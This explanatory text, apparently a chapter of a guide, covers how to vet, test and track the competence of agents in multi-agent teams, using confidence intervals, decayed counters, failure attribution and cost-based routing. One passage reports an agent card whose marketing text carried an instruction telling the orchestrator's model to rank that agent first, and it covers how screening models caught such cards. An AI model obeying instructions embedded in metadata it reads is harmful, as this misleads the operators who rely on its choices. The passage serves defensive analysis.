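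To sign a card, the provider first puts it into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that the same content always produces the same text. It then computes a signature from this text with a private key that only it should hold. The orchestrator puts its copy of the card into the same form and checks the signature with the provider's public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the card since the signing. An encrypted connection protects a card only while it travels between computers. The signature still works after someone has stored the card or passed it through a registry, according to *card signing*, a guide for users of the AG2 agent framework.

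Suppose the newcomer's signed card advertises "99 per cent accurate" formulas. A valid signature shows that the key holder signed that figure, whether the company measured it or made it up. The operator must separately decide whether to trust the organization that holds the key.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million internet domains for public cards and found 310 valid ones. Two people labelled 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. They judged only the text, so "benign" doesn't mean that an agent can do what its card describes. The text itself can be a risk, because the orchestrator's model reads it when choosing an agent. The marketing claims on one cryptocurrency agent's card included an instruction to make that agent the top recommendation.

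Screening by another model catches many such cards, but the results depend heavily on which model does the screening. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28, along with 129 benign cards.

The interface and format fields can go straight into the directory, because a wrong value will show up on the first call. Skills should be entered as claims with zero trials, if at all, since company claims and leaderboards did not help the orchestrators in *DecisionBench* choose better peers.

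### Certificates from third parties

A third party can sign a claim about an agent, just as a provider signs a card. The usual format is a verifiable credential, which is an issuer's signed statement about someone or something else. It works like a diploma that anyone can check with the university's public key.

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes building agent directories for the whole internet from such credentials. A small central index would hold a record of at most 120 bytes for each agent, pointing to a longer document called AgentFacts. This document covers most of what an agent card does and adds performance figures, audits, certificates and expiry dates. Companies, industry groups or certification bodies would sign the claims and could revoke them. An orchestrator could accept only claims from issuers on its own list, or require two independent audits.

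The sample AgentFacts document in the proposal describes a translation agent from Salesforce. It gives a performance score of 4.8, availability of 99.93 per cent over 90 days, the date of the last audit and an identifier for the auditor. It doesn't give the scale of the score, the tasks behind it or the number of trials, so an orchestrator couldn't turn 4.8 into a probability of success. It lists Salesforce as both the agent's provider and the issuer of its certificate. This is only a sample, but it shows that a document can include every field for independent certification and still contain a company's assessment of its own product.

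*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of certification, with a separate credential for every skill and tool that an agent advertises. The skill's distributor or the tool's provider would issue the credential. Before using the agent, an orchestrator would check who issued the credential, whether it belongs to this agent, whether it matches the agent's permissions and whether it is still current. This could stop an agent from advertising algebra software that it has no right to use, but a software company can't vouch for the formulas an agent will write with its product. The design is untested, as the paper leaves performance tests to later work.

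Zhang, Yao and colleagues built a working registry, described in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026). When an agent registers, the registry checks that the applicant controls the internet domain it names. It then links the agent's identity to a public key and a version number, and records the registration in a log that makes later tampering visible. Registration takes 58 milliseconds on average, which is far too short to test the agent's work. Zhang and colleagues warn that a valid identity guarantees neither correct answers nor good behaviour.

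A certifier can vouch only for what it can verify. A registry can verify who controls a domain, and an operator can verify which permissions it has granted, but certifying competence requires a test. A useful certificate would therefore contain the same evidence as the example directory entry, along with the examiner's name. If the result is false, the signature at least identifies whom to hold responsible. If the company changes the model the next day, the certificate will still pass a signature check until it expires or the issuer finds out and revokes it.

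### Giving the agent a test

Even an honest certificate describes the agent's performance on the examiner's tasks, which may differ from the council's. To find out how the agent performs on the council's tasks, the operator can give it a qualification test, a set of tasks with known answers that it attempts before joining the team. These should be a random sample of the team's real work. The street-lamp operator could list every request for a savings formula from the past year and pick some at random. Choosing the tidiest requests would make the agent look more capable than it is. If the directory has separate entries for easy and hard tasks, the operator should draw a sample for each.

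The agent must not have seen the test cases before. A public benchmark may be in its model's training data, and the agent may find a council report containing the answer with a single search. The operator should use unpublished cases, remove the answers from every file and memory store the agent can open, and avoid tuning the agent's instructions on cases that will be used to test it. If the agent belongs to an outside company, that company receives the questions during the test, so a retest will need new ones.

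The test should otherwise use the same model version, instructions, tools and token limit as the job, with a fresh context for each case. A program should mark the outcomes. It can put the figures for several lamps into each formula and compare the savings with the known answers, so any correct way of writing the formula passes. A case that runs out of time counts as a failure. Asking another model whether the answers look right is a poor substitute. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the reviewing copies predicted that between 61 and 77 per cent of the work would succeed, but only 22 to 35 per cent did. All candidates should take the same cases, so that the directory can also record which failures they share.

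Suppose, with invented results, that the newcomer solves 8 of 10 cases. An agent with a true success rate of 60 per cent would do at least this well about one time in six, so it would be rash to record "80 per cent" and leave it there. A 95 per cent interval shows how far off the figure could be. One standard way to calculate it, the Wilson method, keeps every possible true rate p for which the observed rate is no more than 1.96 standard errors away:

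|0.8 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10)

If p is 0.49, the right-hand side is 1.96 × 0.158, or 0.31, which is the distance from 0.49 to 0.80, so the lower limit is 49 per cent. The same calculation above 0.80 gives an upper limit of 94 per cent. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method, which Barkan and colleagues used in their work-offer experiment, gives 44 to 97 per cent. With either method, ten cases are too few to tell whether the newcomer fails half the time or almost never.

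More cases narrow the interval. The costs in the table assume 6,000 tokens per case, as in the example directory entry.

| Result | 95% interval (Wilson) | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in 10 | 49–94% | 60,000 |
| 40 in 50 | 67–89% | 300,000 |
| 80 in 100 | 71–87% | 600,000 |
| 320 in 400 | 76–84% | 2,400,000 |

Ten times as many cases make the interval only about a third as wide, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. How many cases the operator needs depends on the decision. If the current mathematics agent solved 6 of the same 10 cases, its interval would run from 31 to 83 per cent, and the operator couldn't tell which agent was better. If it solved 60 of 100 and the newcomer solved 80, the intervals would be 50 to 69 and 71 to 87 per cent, and the newcomer would be clearly better. A short test can still rule out a bad agent. Two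 successes in 10 give an interval of 6 to 51 per cent, so an operator who needs 80 per cent can stop testing that agent.

Short tests are especially misleading when there are many candidates. Suppose 20 agents all have a true success rate of 60 per cent and each attempts 10 cases. If their results are independent, there is about a 61 per cent chance that at least one will score 9 or 10. An operator who selects the top scorer and copies its score into the directory will probably record a figure that is far too high. The operator can avoid this by using the first test only to choose a candidate, then testing it on new cases and recording the second result.

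The interval accounts only for chance in which cases the operator drew. It doesn't account for differences between those cases and next year's work, and it treats the cases as independent. Ten questions about one council report may all depend on the same misread table, and ten attempts at each of ten cases are not equivalent to a hundred cases. If the operator can find only ten good cases, the entry should keep its wide interval. The newcomer can begin with formulas that someone will check anyway, and the results from that work will gradually narrow the interval.

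## Updating the directory from results

Once the newcomer joins the street-lamp team, every formula that someone checks adds a trial to the 10 from its qualification test. The simplest way for the directory to turn these results into a new competence estimate is to count them.

### Counting successes and failures

For each agent and kind of task, the directory keeps a number of successes, s, and a number of failures, f. Dividing s by the total would give an agent with one success in one trial a score of 100 per cent. The usual remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

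estimate = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

This is equivalent to starting with a uniform Beta prior. A Beta distribution describes how plausible each possible success rate is, and the uniform version treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible. After the newcomer's 8 successes and 2 failures, the distribution is Beta(9, 3). Its mean is 9/12, or 75 per cent, and 95 per cent of its probability lies between 48 and 94 per cent, almost the same range as the Wilson interval for these results.

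If the newcomer gets its next formula wrong, the distribution becomes Beta(9, 4) and the estimate falls to 9/13, or 69 per cent. The established mathematics agent has 68 successes in 80 trials, so the same mistake would lower its estimate only from 84 to 83 per cent.

*MiniRep* (2026), a method for weighting agents in debates by reputation, uses a moving average. Each new score is 85 per cent of the old score plus 15 per cent of the latest result. If each result were either a success or a failure, one failure would lower an agent's score from 85 per cent to 72 per cent, whether the agent had completed eight trials or eight hundred. The average adapts quickly, but it doesn't record the number of trials, which an orchestrator needs when it compares two agents.

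A program should do the arithmetic for updating the directory. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), which studies agents that negotiate with each other repeatedly, the language model only counts events in the public transcript, and code computes trust from the counts. The model can still miscount, but the same counts always produce the same trust estimate.

### How fast to forget

Permanent counts assume that an agent's ability never changes. To let old results fade, the directory can multiply both counts by a factor γ, slightly below one, before it adds each new result:

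s ← γs + r

f ← γf + (1 − r)

Here r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If γ is 0.98, the latest result has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.98, and one from 50 results ago 0.36. The weights never add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50, so the directory has an effective memory of about 50 results.

A longer memory gives steadier estimates but takes longer to register a change. The table shows how many results it takes for the estimate to move halfway to a new success rate, and how far the estimate typically is from the true rate by chance when that rate stays at 80 per cent.

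| Factor γ | Effective memory | Results needed to move halfway | Typical error from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 9 points |
| 0.98 | 50 | 34 | 4 points |
| 0.995 | 200 | 138 | 2 points |

Decay also limits how high an agent's trust score can go. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, trust stays between 1/12 and 11/12, the limits the formula gives when at most ten trials' worth of evidence can accumulate. Even a perfect agent could never score above 92 per cent, so an orchestrator that needs to distinguish 95 per cent from 99 per cent must let evidence decay more slowly.

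If old results lose weight only as new ones arrive, an idle agent's record never decays. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, makes reputation decay over time so that old successes don't give an agent permanent authority. But time-based decay also discards good evidence about an agent that hasn't changed. Software agents mostly change at identifiable moments, when someone replaces the model or edits the agent's instructions. A team that learns of these changes can let records decay slowly and reset an agent's record when that agent changes.

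### Estimating competence without fixed categories

To keep counts, the directory must sort every task into a category. A savings formula with a tariff that changes in July is partly mathematics and partly document retrieval, so neither category fits well. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) replaces the categories with directions in a mathematical space. A central model reads each question, and the system converts the model's internal representation into a list of numbers, φ, scaled to have length one. If two questions are similar, their lists should point in similar directions.

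Each agent, or "peer", has a square matrix M that starts with zeros everywhere. After the peer answers, an outside source supplies a mark c, which is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The system then updates the matrix:

M ← γM + ηcφφᵀ

The product φφᵀ is a square table of each number in φ multiplied by every number in φ, and η sets the size of the update. The system estimates how well the peer will do on a new question by computing φᵀMφ.

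With only two axes, mathematics and retrieval, a pure mathematics question has the direction (1, 0), a pure retrieval question has (0, 1), and a mixed question might have (0.8, 0.6). The following invented history uses γ = 0.9 and η = 1.

| After this result | Mathematics entry | Cross entry | Retrieval entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics question, right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval question, wrong | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |
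| Mixed question, right | 1.45 | 0.48 | −0.54 |

Before the peer answers the mixed question, its score for that question is 0.8² × 0.9 − 0.6² × 1 = 0.22, because its strength in mathematics slightly outweighs its weakness in retrieval. After it answers correctly, its score for another such question is 1.19, including 0.46 from the cross entry. That entry holds evidence about tasks that combine the two skills, which separate counts for mathematics and retrieval would not record.

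The score isn't a probability, and it doesn't show how much evidence there is. A score of zero can mean that a peer has no history or that its successes and failures cancel out. A directory that uses such a matrix should therefore keep the ordinary counts too.

Feng and colleagues use Weyl's inequality to show that, after the old matrix decays, a single result can move each eigenvalue of M by at most η. The eigenvalues measure the strength of the record along the matrix's main directions. In the example, the mixed question moves them from 0.81 and −0.90 to 1.56 and −0.65, shifts of 0.75 and 0.25 against a limit of 1. One unusual result therefore can't overturn a long record. But the limit is the same for correct and incorrect marks, and a run of incorrect marks builds up like any other evidence. A decayed counter has much the same protection, because each result adds at most one to a count.

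A second matrix, G, tracks which peers tend to be right or wrong together. For each question, the system subtracts the group's average mark from each peer's mark, multiplies the two differences for each pair of peers, and adds the products to a decayed copy of G. Suppose peers A and B are right and C is wrong. Their marks are 1, 1 and −1, the average is 1/3, and the differences are 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. With an update size of one, this adds 4/9 to the entry for A and B and subtracts 8/9 from each entry that pairs one of them with C.

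The changes would be the same if A and B were wrong and C were right. If all three were wrong, every difference would be zero and the question would add nothing to G. If every agent misread the same tariff table, for example, G would not change, even though this is the clearest case of correlated errors. So G can't replace the directory's count of shared failures.

An orchestrator can use the memory in three ways. In routing, it sends the question to the peer with the highest score before any peer has answered. In weighted voting, it adds up the scores of the peers that gave each answer and chooses the answer with the largest total. In steering, the system uses a vector computed from Mφ to alter the central model's internal states in the upper half of its layers while the model judges whether to trust each peer's answer. The system measures how much the model favours "Yes" over "No" and combines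 this with G to choose a peer. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't usually offer.

### What the memory adds

Feng and colleagues tested steering with five central models and three small peers, one strongest at mathematics, one at retrieval and one at coding. To simulate a change in reliability, they swapped two peers' answers and marks on questions that the usually strongest peer got right and the other got wrong. They swapped 0, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the eligible questions in a 2,685-question test. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the method chose a correct answer.

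| Method | No swaps | 50% swapped | 90% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B alone | 61.01 | 52.89 | 46.22 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with Σ-Mem | 63.87 | 56.42 | 71.10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 66.48 | 68.94 | 70.99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with Σ-Mem | 71.84 | 65.96 | 76.95 |
| Decayed Beta counter | 51.43 | 58.18 | 75.23 |
| Best single peer, chosen in hindsight | 55.68 | 62.91 | 75.79 |

The most striking result is that the smallest model rose from 46.22 to 71.10 per cent with Σ-Mem. Without the memory, it kept choosing the peer that had become the weakest. But the decayed counter did better than the small model with Σ-Mem, even though it kept only one record per peer and didn't use the question. After so many swaps, one peer was the best choice for most questions, and counting was enough to find it. The result therefore shows that it helps to remember which peers were right, but it doesn't show a benefit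 from using a matrix to do so.

The unswapped questions are better evidence for the matrix, because the best peer depends on the subject. Routing with Σ-Mem scored between 65 and 77 per cent on them, depending on which central model encoded the questions, compared with 51 for the counter. A separate counter for each subject would be harder to beat. On six benchmarks outside the training subjects, routing scored about 60.7 per cent overall, while choosing the best peer for each benchmark in hindsight would have scored 60.79. If a team's tasks fall into clear categories, ordinary counts for each category may work almost as well as the matrix.

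When researchers swapped the answers to half the eligible questions, Σ-Mem made four of the five central models perform worse. Past results were a poor guide because the models could not tell from a question whether its answers had been swapped. The larger models did better by judging the answers themselves.

The system also depends on correct marks from outside. Feng and colleagues never counted the central model's judgement as a mark. When they raised the share of questions with marks from 5 to 100 per cent, accuracy rose too. Each marked question included a mark for every peer. An orchestrator that gives each task to one agent gets only that agent's result, so it would gather evidence more slowly and have nothing to put in G.

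### Rating traits from the history

A success rate doesn't show why an agent fails. A coding agent that misunderstands formulas needs different treatment from one that understands them but withholds its test results. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) has agents rate each other on warmth and competence, which psychologists find are the two main dimensions on which people judge one another. Explicit Trait Inference (ETI) uses a language model to interpret past interactions, as does Epistemic Context Learning, which uses them to calibrate trust in peers.

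Warmth covers goal alignment, collaboration, trustworthiness and maliciousness. Competence covers the ability to carry out actions, reliability, adaptability and efficiency. After each interaction, an agent reviews what its partner did, rates the partner from 1 to 7 on each trait, and briefly notes the evidence. The system adds these profiles to the agent's context before its next decision. The method needs only prompts, so it works with any model.

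The first tests of ETI used two economic games. In the Stag Hunt, two players each earn 5 if both successfully hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Hunting a hare earns 2 whatever the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates, but both lose if both betray. An agent running on Qwen3-8B played 50 rounds against a scripted opponent with set probabilities of cooperating and of carrying out its move successfully. The comparison agent saw the same history and reasoned about it, but wrote no profile. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false identifications.

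| Measure | Prisoner's Dilemma: without ETI | With ETI | Stag Hunt: without ETI | With ETI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying competence (F1) | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Identifying cooperation (F1) | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Choosing the best move (F1) | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Deviation from the best payoff | 135% | 78% | 65% | 15% |

ETI cut the payoff loss by 42 per cent in the first game and 77 per cent in the second, which shows that writing down an assessment helps a small model use its evidence. Simply counting each opponent's moves might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't include that comparison. Even the noisiest opponents followed their usual tendency 85 per cent of the time, so an opponent's more common move over nine rounds would reveal its tendency more than 99 per cent of the time.

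MultiAgentBench's team tasks are more realistic but less suited to counting. Abdurahman and colleagues ran 100 trials each of coding, research, bargaining and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden enemies. In Werewolf, villagers running on GPT-4o-mini won 26 per cent of games without profiles, 32 per cent with profiles they wrote themselves and 44 per cent with profiles written by Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini's ratings clustered at the favourable end of the scale, so they distinguished less between players. Villagers running on Qwen3-8B won 54 per cent of games without profiles and 64 per cent with their own, a difference that chance could easily produce in 100 games per condition.

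The results elsewhere were mixed. When Qwen agents could all talk to each other while coding, their coordination score, judged by another language model, rose from 74 to 86 with their own profiles, but they used about twice as many tokens. Their task score fell from 57.4 to 56.8 because their score for meeting the task's preset targets fell from 52.3 to 48.7, which outweighed a rise in their code quality score from 62.5 to 64.9.

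ETI profiles are also slow to change, because the prompts are written to elicit stable patterns. When the researchers reversed an opponent's traits halfway through the Stag Hunt, agents with profiles recognized its new competence less well than agents without them (0.59 versus 0.71) and made worse decisions. A directory should list such a profile beside the counts as another agent's opinion, with its date and evidence. The profile may help an operator find out why an agent fails, but it shouldn't change the competence estimate.

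### When the outcome is late or unknown

The council may not learn how much the new lamps save until it has a year of electricity bills. For many other tasks, nobody will ever find out whether the answer was right. Agreement from other agents or approval from a reviewing model is not enough to count an answer as a success, because agents on the same model can make the same mistake and reviewing models often approve work that fails.

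The absence of complaints is just as misleading. Suppose an agent writes 100 formulas, 20 of them wrong, and the council notices five of the errors. If the directory counts the other 95 as successes, it will overstate the agent's success rate by 15 points. The directory should count unchecked work as neither success nor failure, and the operator should check a random sample. If the operator checks 20 of the 100 formulas at random, the estimate will be imprecise but not biased. Complaints can help the operator find faults, but they shouldn't enter this estimate, because almost all of them report failures.

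The directory should store each unfinished trial with the agent's name, its model version, the kind of task and the date, so that a late result is recorded for the version that did the work. That result should get the weight it would now have if it had arrived on time, so that old performance doesn't count as recent. With a decay factor of 0.98 per task, a result from 100 tasks ago should enter with a weight of 0.13.

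Failures and successes can also take different amounts of time to detect. A crash is obvious within seconds, but confirming that a savings estimate was correct may take a year. If the directory counts each result as it arrives, a new agent will look worse than it is for most of that year. The operator can avoid this by counting only tasks old enough for either outcome to be known.

### Finding out which agent failed

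The council can discover that its final estimate is wrong without learning which agent made the mistake. Recording a failure for all four agents each time would make their records identical. Finding the responsible agent and the step where the failure occurred is called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task that contains 184 failed runs. Human annotators labelled the decisive step in each run, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the first methods found the right step in 25.5 per cent of cases in one part of the benchmark and 8.8 per cent in the other.

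Accuracy has since improved considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps relied on which earlier ones, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. On Who&When, its best version identifies the agent at fault 72.3 per cent of the time and the faulty step 52.7 per cent. A model given the whole log and asked what went wrong identifies the agent about 62 per cent of the time, but the step only 15 to 18 per cent.

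Knowing where information came from doesn't show which agent got it wrong. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error passed into the final answer. BLADE therefore also checks whether each agent used its source correctly, which raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over mapping the connections alone.

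| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| DeFA, natural failures | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| BLADE, natural failures in hand-built teams | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| BLADE, natural failures in automatically built teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| BLADE, average of five sets, three with planted errors | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| DeFA, planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Planted errors make finding the faulty step look easier than it is. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, was built by inserting an error into each successful run and keeping the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This makes the cause certain, but it can leave clues to which step was changed. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple word-based classifier that looks at each step separately and can't compare steps. From the agents' written reasoning alone, it found 95 to 100 per cent of the faulty steps in two of the benchmark's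 systems. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7 per cent of planted errors but only 20 per cent of natural ones. Results on natural failures are therefore a better guide for a working team.

Fuller logs help trace failures to their source. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with logs of everything each agent received and produced. When given the correct answer to the task, their best method that didn't rerun the system found the agent responsible in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. Without the answer, it found them in 59.1 and 26.1 per cent. Removing the agents' inputs and the description of the system reduced step accuracy from 30 to 17 per cent, even with the correct answer. People also find it difficult to locate the source of a failure. The annotators' first labels had agreement scores of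 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

A hypothetical example shows how such accuracy would affect a directory. Suppose the mathematics agent causes 40 of a team's 100 failures and the other three agents cause 20 each. If a tool identifies the right agent 70 per cent of the time and its errors are spread evenly, it will attribute 34 failures to the mathematics agent and 22 to each of the others. The mathematics agent still has the most failures, but its gap over the others shrinks from 20 to 12. If the tool tends to select whichever agent acted last, the distortion could be larger, and collecting more failures wouldn't remove it.

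Blame for a failure is also different from incompetence. Chen and colleagues assign a failure to a checking agent if its job was to catch an earlier mistake and it didn't. That is useful for repairing the team, but if the mathematics agent wrote the wrong formula, the directory should record that error under the mathematics agent as well as the missed error under the checking agent.

Some failures shouldn't count against any agent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 runs in which poor coordination and flawed system design did as much harm as individual models' errors. If the program that passes messages drops the July notice, the failure shouldn't go on the coding agent's record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out faults in the grading program and the computing environment before blaming an agent. It also advises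 recording automated suggestions of blame separately from those a reviewer has accepted.

The most reliable approach is to have a program check each agent's own output wherever possible, as in the qualification test, rather than infer which agent caused a failure. Automated attribution can help people investigate the remaining failures, but it should not change any agent's competence estimate by itself.

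### Agents with few results

An agent that has succeeded in its only trial has an estimated success rate of 67 per cent under the uniform prior, with a 95 per cent range of 16 to 99. Narrow categories make entries with few trials common. If the directory splits 80 trials evenly among 20 kinds of task, each entry will have only four.

A prior based on the agent's past results can help. If an agent succeeds at 80 per cent of its work overall, the directory could start its entry for a new kind of task with four imaginary successes and one imaginary failure. One real failure would then lower the estimate from 80 to 67 per cent, rather than from 50 to 33 per cent with the uniform prior. The imaginary results should be based on similar tasks and carry little weight, so that a few real results can outweigh them, and the directory should never report them as real trials.

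The orchestrator has to give little-used agents occasional work. If a good agent fails its first two tasks and the orchestrator stops using it, no new results will arrive to raise the estimate of its ability, and more calculation can't correct for the unlucky start.

### When an agent changes

Every result in the directory describes an agent as it was when it did the work. Human groups are slow to adjust when their members change. In a 2007 experiment by Lewis and others, groups that replaced a member kept their old division of labour unless someone coached them to reconsider it. In an agent team, a program can force this reconsideration by marking the affected estimates as out of date and scheduling a new test whenever the operator replaces an agent's model or changes its instructions or tools.

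When an agent is replaced by a new version, the directory needs a rule for how much of the old record to keep. Suppose the old version of the mathematics agent got 68 of 80 formulas right, and the new version gets 12 of its first 20 right.

| Treatment of the old record | New estimate |
|---|---|
| Keep all 80 trials | 79% |
| Keep the old success rate, but count it as 10 trials | 67% |
| Discard it | 59% |

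If an agent's instructions or model change, keeping its full record may hide a serious decline. After a small change to the instructions, the agent will probably behave much as before, so it makes sense to count the old record as only a few trials. After a change of model, discarding the record is safer.

An outside provider may replace a model without telling anyone, so the program that updates the directory also has to check for unexplained changes in performance. An agent with a true success rate of 85 per cent has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of failing 8 or more of 20 tasks, so an alarm set at 8 failures will seldom be false for any one agent. But if the program checks 20 such agents on new results each week, the weekly chance of at least one false alarm is about 11 per cent. An alarm should therefore lead to a retest, not an immediate demotion. If several agents decline in the same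 week, the operator should first check whether the tasks have become harder or the marking program has broken.

A model change can also make other entries wrong. If the mathematics agent switches to the coding agent's model, the two may start making the same mistakes, and the old count of shared failures will make a second opinion look more valuable than it is.

An entry can also go out of date when an agent improves. If an update makes a weak agent the best on the team at a task, an orchestrator that relies on the old estimate will keep sending the task to other agents and never collect the results that would correct that estimate.

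## Assigning tasks from the directory

The orchestrator can use the directory's competence estimate for each agent to decide which one gets the next task. The agent with the highest success rate may cost ten times as much as one that is nearly as good. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how much damage a mistake would do.

### The routing rule

For each agent that has the tools and authority for the task, the orchestrator calculates:

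expected cost = running cost + (1 − p) × cost of a failure

Here p is the agent's competence estimate for that kind of task, and the running cost includes the tokens needed to hand the work over. The task goes to the agent with the lowest total. Because p must be a probability, a score like the one Σ-Mem uses for routing would have to be converted first.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time and costs 10 per task, while a cheap agent succeeds 85 per cent of the time and costs 1. If a failure costs 50, the average total cost per task is 12.5 for the strong agent and 8.5 for the cheap one. If a failure costs 200, the totals are 20 and 31. The strong agent costs 9 more and prevents one failure in every ten tasks, so it is the better choice when a failure costs more than 9/0.10 = 90. The operator only needs to know whether a failure costs more or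 less than that. An error in a rough savings figure for an internal meeting may cost less than 90, while an error in an estimate that the council will borrow money against probably costs far more.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use the same rule but add prices for waiting and for declining to answer. They also show how to estimate the cost of a failure. For a medical diagnosis, they multiply a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, about 1 in 1,500, and get $333. This figure is surely too low because it leaves out the harm to the patient. In their tests on difficult mathematics problems, expensive reasoning models were better value than cheaper models once an error cost more than one cent, if waiting was free. When waiting cost $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $10 per error. For important work,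 an agent's mistakes will often cost much more than running it.

The switching point is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. If the cheap agent's 85 per cent comes from 80 trials, its true rate could plausibly be between 76 and 91 per cent, which would put the switching point between 47 and 225. For a single task, the orchestrator should still use its best estimate. But if failures cost between 47 and 225 and the same choice will come up often, further testing could change the decision and save more than it costs.

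### Paying for a check

The orchestrator can also give the task to the cheap agent, have the result checked and have the strong agent redo any work that fails. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker's costs this way, adding up the costs of the AI's attempt, the check and any rework. The orchestrator must also count the loss from errors the check misses.

Suppose the check costs 2, finds 80 per cent of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. In 100 tasks, the cheap agent makes 15 mistakes, of which the check finds 12 and misses 3. The strong agent redoes those 12 tasks, so the average running cost is 1 + 2 + 0.12 × 10 = 4.2 per task. If it fails on 5 per cent of them, 3.6 answers in 100 will still be wrong on average. But the strong agent may fail only on tasks that the cheap agent also gets wrong. It would then fail on an average of a third of the 12, leaving 7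 wrong answers in 100.

| Cost of a failure | Cheap agent alone | Strong agent alone | Cheap agent with check, unrelated failures | Cheap agent with check, shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| 90 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
| 400 | 61.0 | 30.0 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

When a failure costs 90, the two agents are equally good choices on their own, but using the cheap agent and checking its work is better than either. When a failure costs 400, the best choice depends on whether the agents fail on the same tasks, so the orchestrator needs the directory's count of shared failures.

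A check is a waste of money if no result would change the decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) works out when this happens for an agent that can act on a stored memory, check it first or decline to act. Suppose the retrieval agent's stored tariff has a 20 per cent chance of being out of date. Asking a council officer costs 10, and a quick automated check gives the right verdict 80 per cent of the time. The chance that the tariff is out of date falls to 6 per cent if the automated check approves it and rises to 50 per cent if the check rejects it.

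The check can then help only if using a wrong tariff would cost between 20 and 170. Below 20, using even a rejected tariff is cheaper on average than asking the officer. Above 170, even an approved tariff is too risky, so the agent should ask the officer straight away. Within the range, the check must also cost less than it saves. If a wrong tariff would cost 100, the check saves 2.8.

Where the check takes place also matters. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) points out that checking an agent's input removes only inherited errors. Suppose the coding agent receives a wrong tariff one time in ten, a failure costs 90, and a better check would catch 90 per cent of wrong tariffs instead of 60. If the coding agent makes its own mistakes on 5 per cent of tasks, the better check saves 90 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 2.6 per task. If it makes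 them on half of all tasks, the saving falls to 1.35, because half of the tasks with a corrected tariff would fail anyway. If the better check costs 2 more per task, it is worth buying only in the first case.

### When no agent is good enough

The same calculation can include a person. Suppose a council engineer can derive the formula for 40 and is always right. If the two agents fail in the same cases, the engineer becomes the cheapest choice once a failure costs more than 600. If their failures are unrelated, using the cheap agent and checking its work remains cheaper until a failure costs about 1,000. Engineers also make mistakes, which raises both thresholds.

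Gupta (2026) tested this kind of rule on IT help desk requests in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*. Gupta set a penalty of 0 for automatically sending a request to the right department, 1 for having a person sort it, and 5 for automatically sending it to the wrong department. Automatic sorting was therefore worthwhile only if it was at least 80 per cent likely to be right, because a 20 per cent chance of a penalty of 5 averages out to 1, the same as having a person sort the request.

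A simple statistical classifier trained on 33,486 past requests cut the average cost from 0.763 to 0.472 by passing uncertain cases to a person, and reduced wrong automatic decisions from 15.3 to 3.5 per cent of requests. Gupta also tried four small or older language models, each with and without examples. After Gupta adjusted their stated confidence to match their actual accuracy, seven of the eight set-ups sent every request to a person, and the eighth handled only 19 of 1,000 itself. The best of them was right 48 per cent of the time. These results show that the option of asking a person can't make a weak agent useful, because the rule will never choose an agent that is never reliable enough. They don't show that language models in general are bad at the job, since the models tested had at most 24 examples and no definitions of the categories.

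One model stated 100 per cent confidence for every request, so no adjustment could show which ones to pass on.

### Trying agents other than the current best

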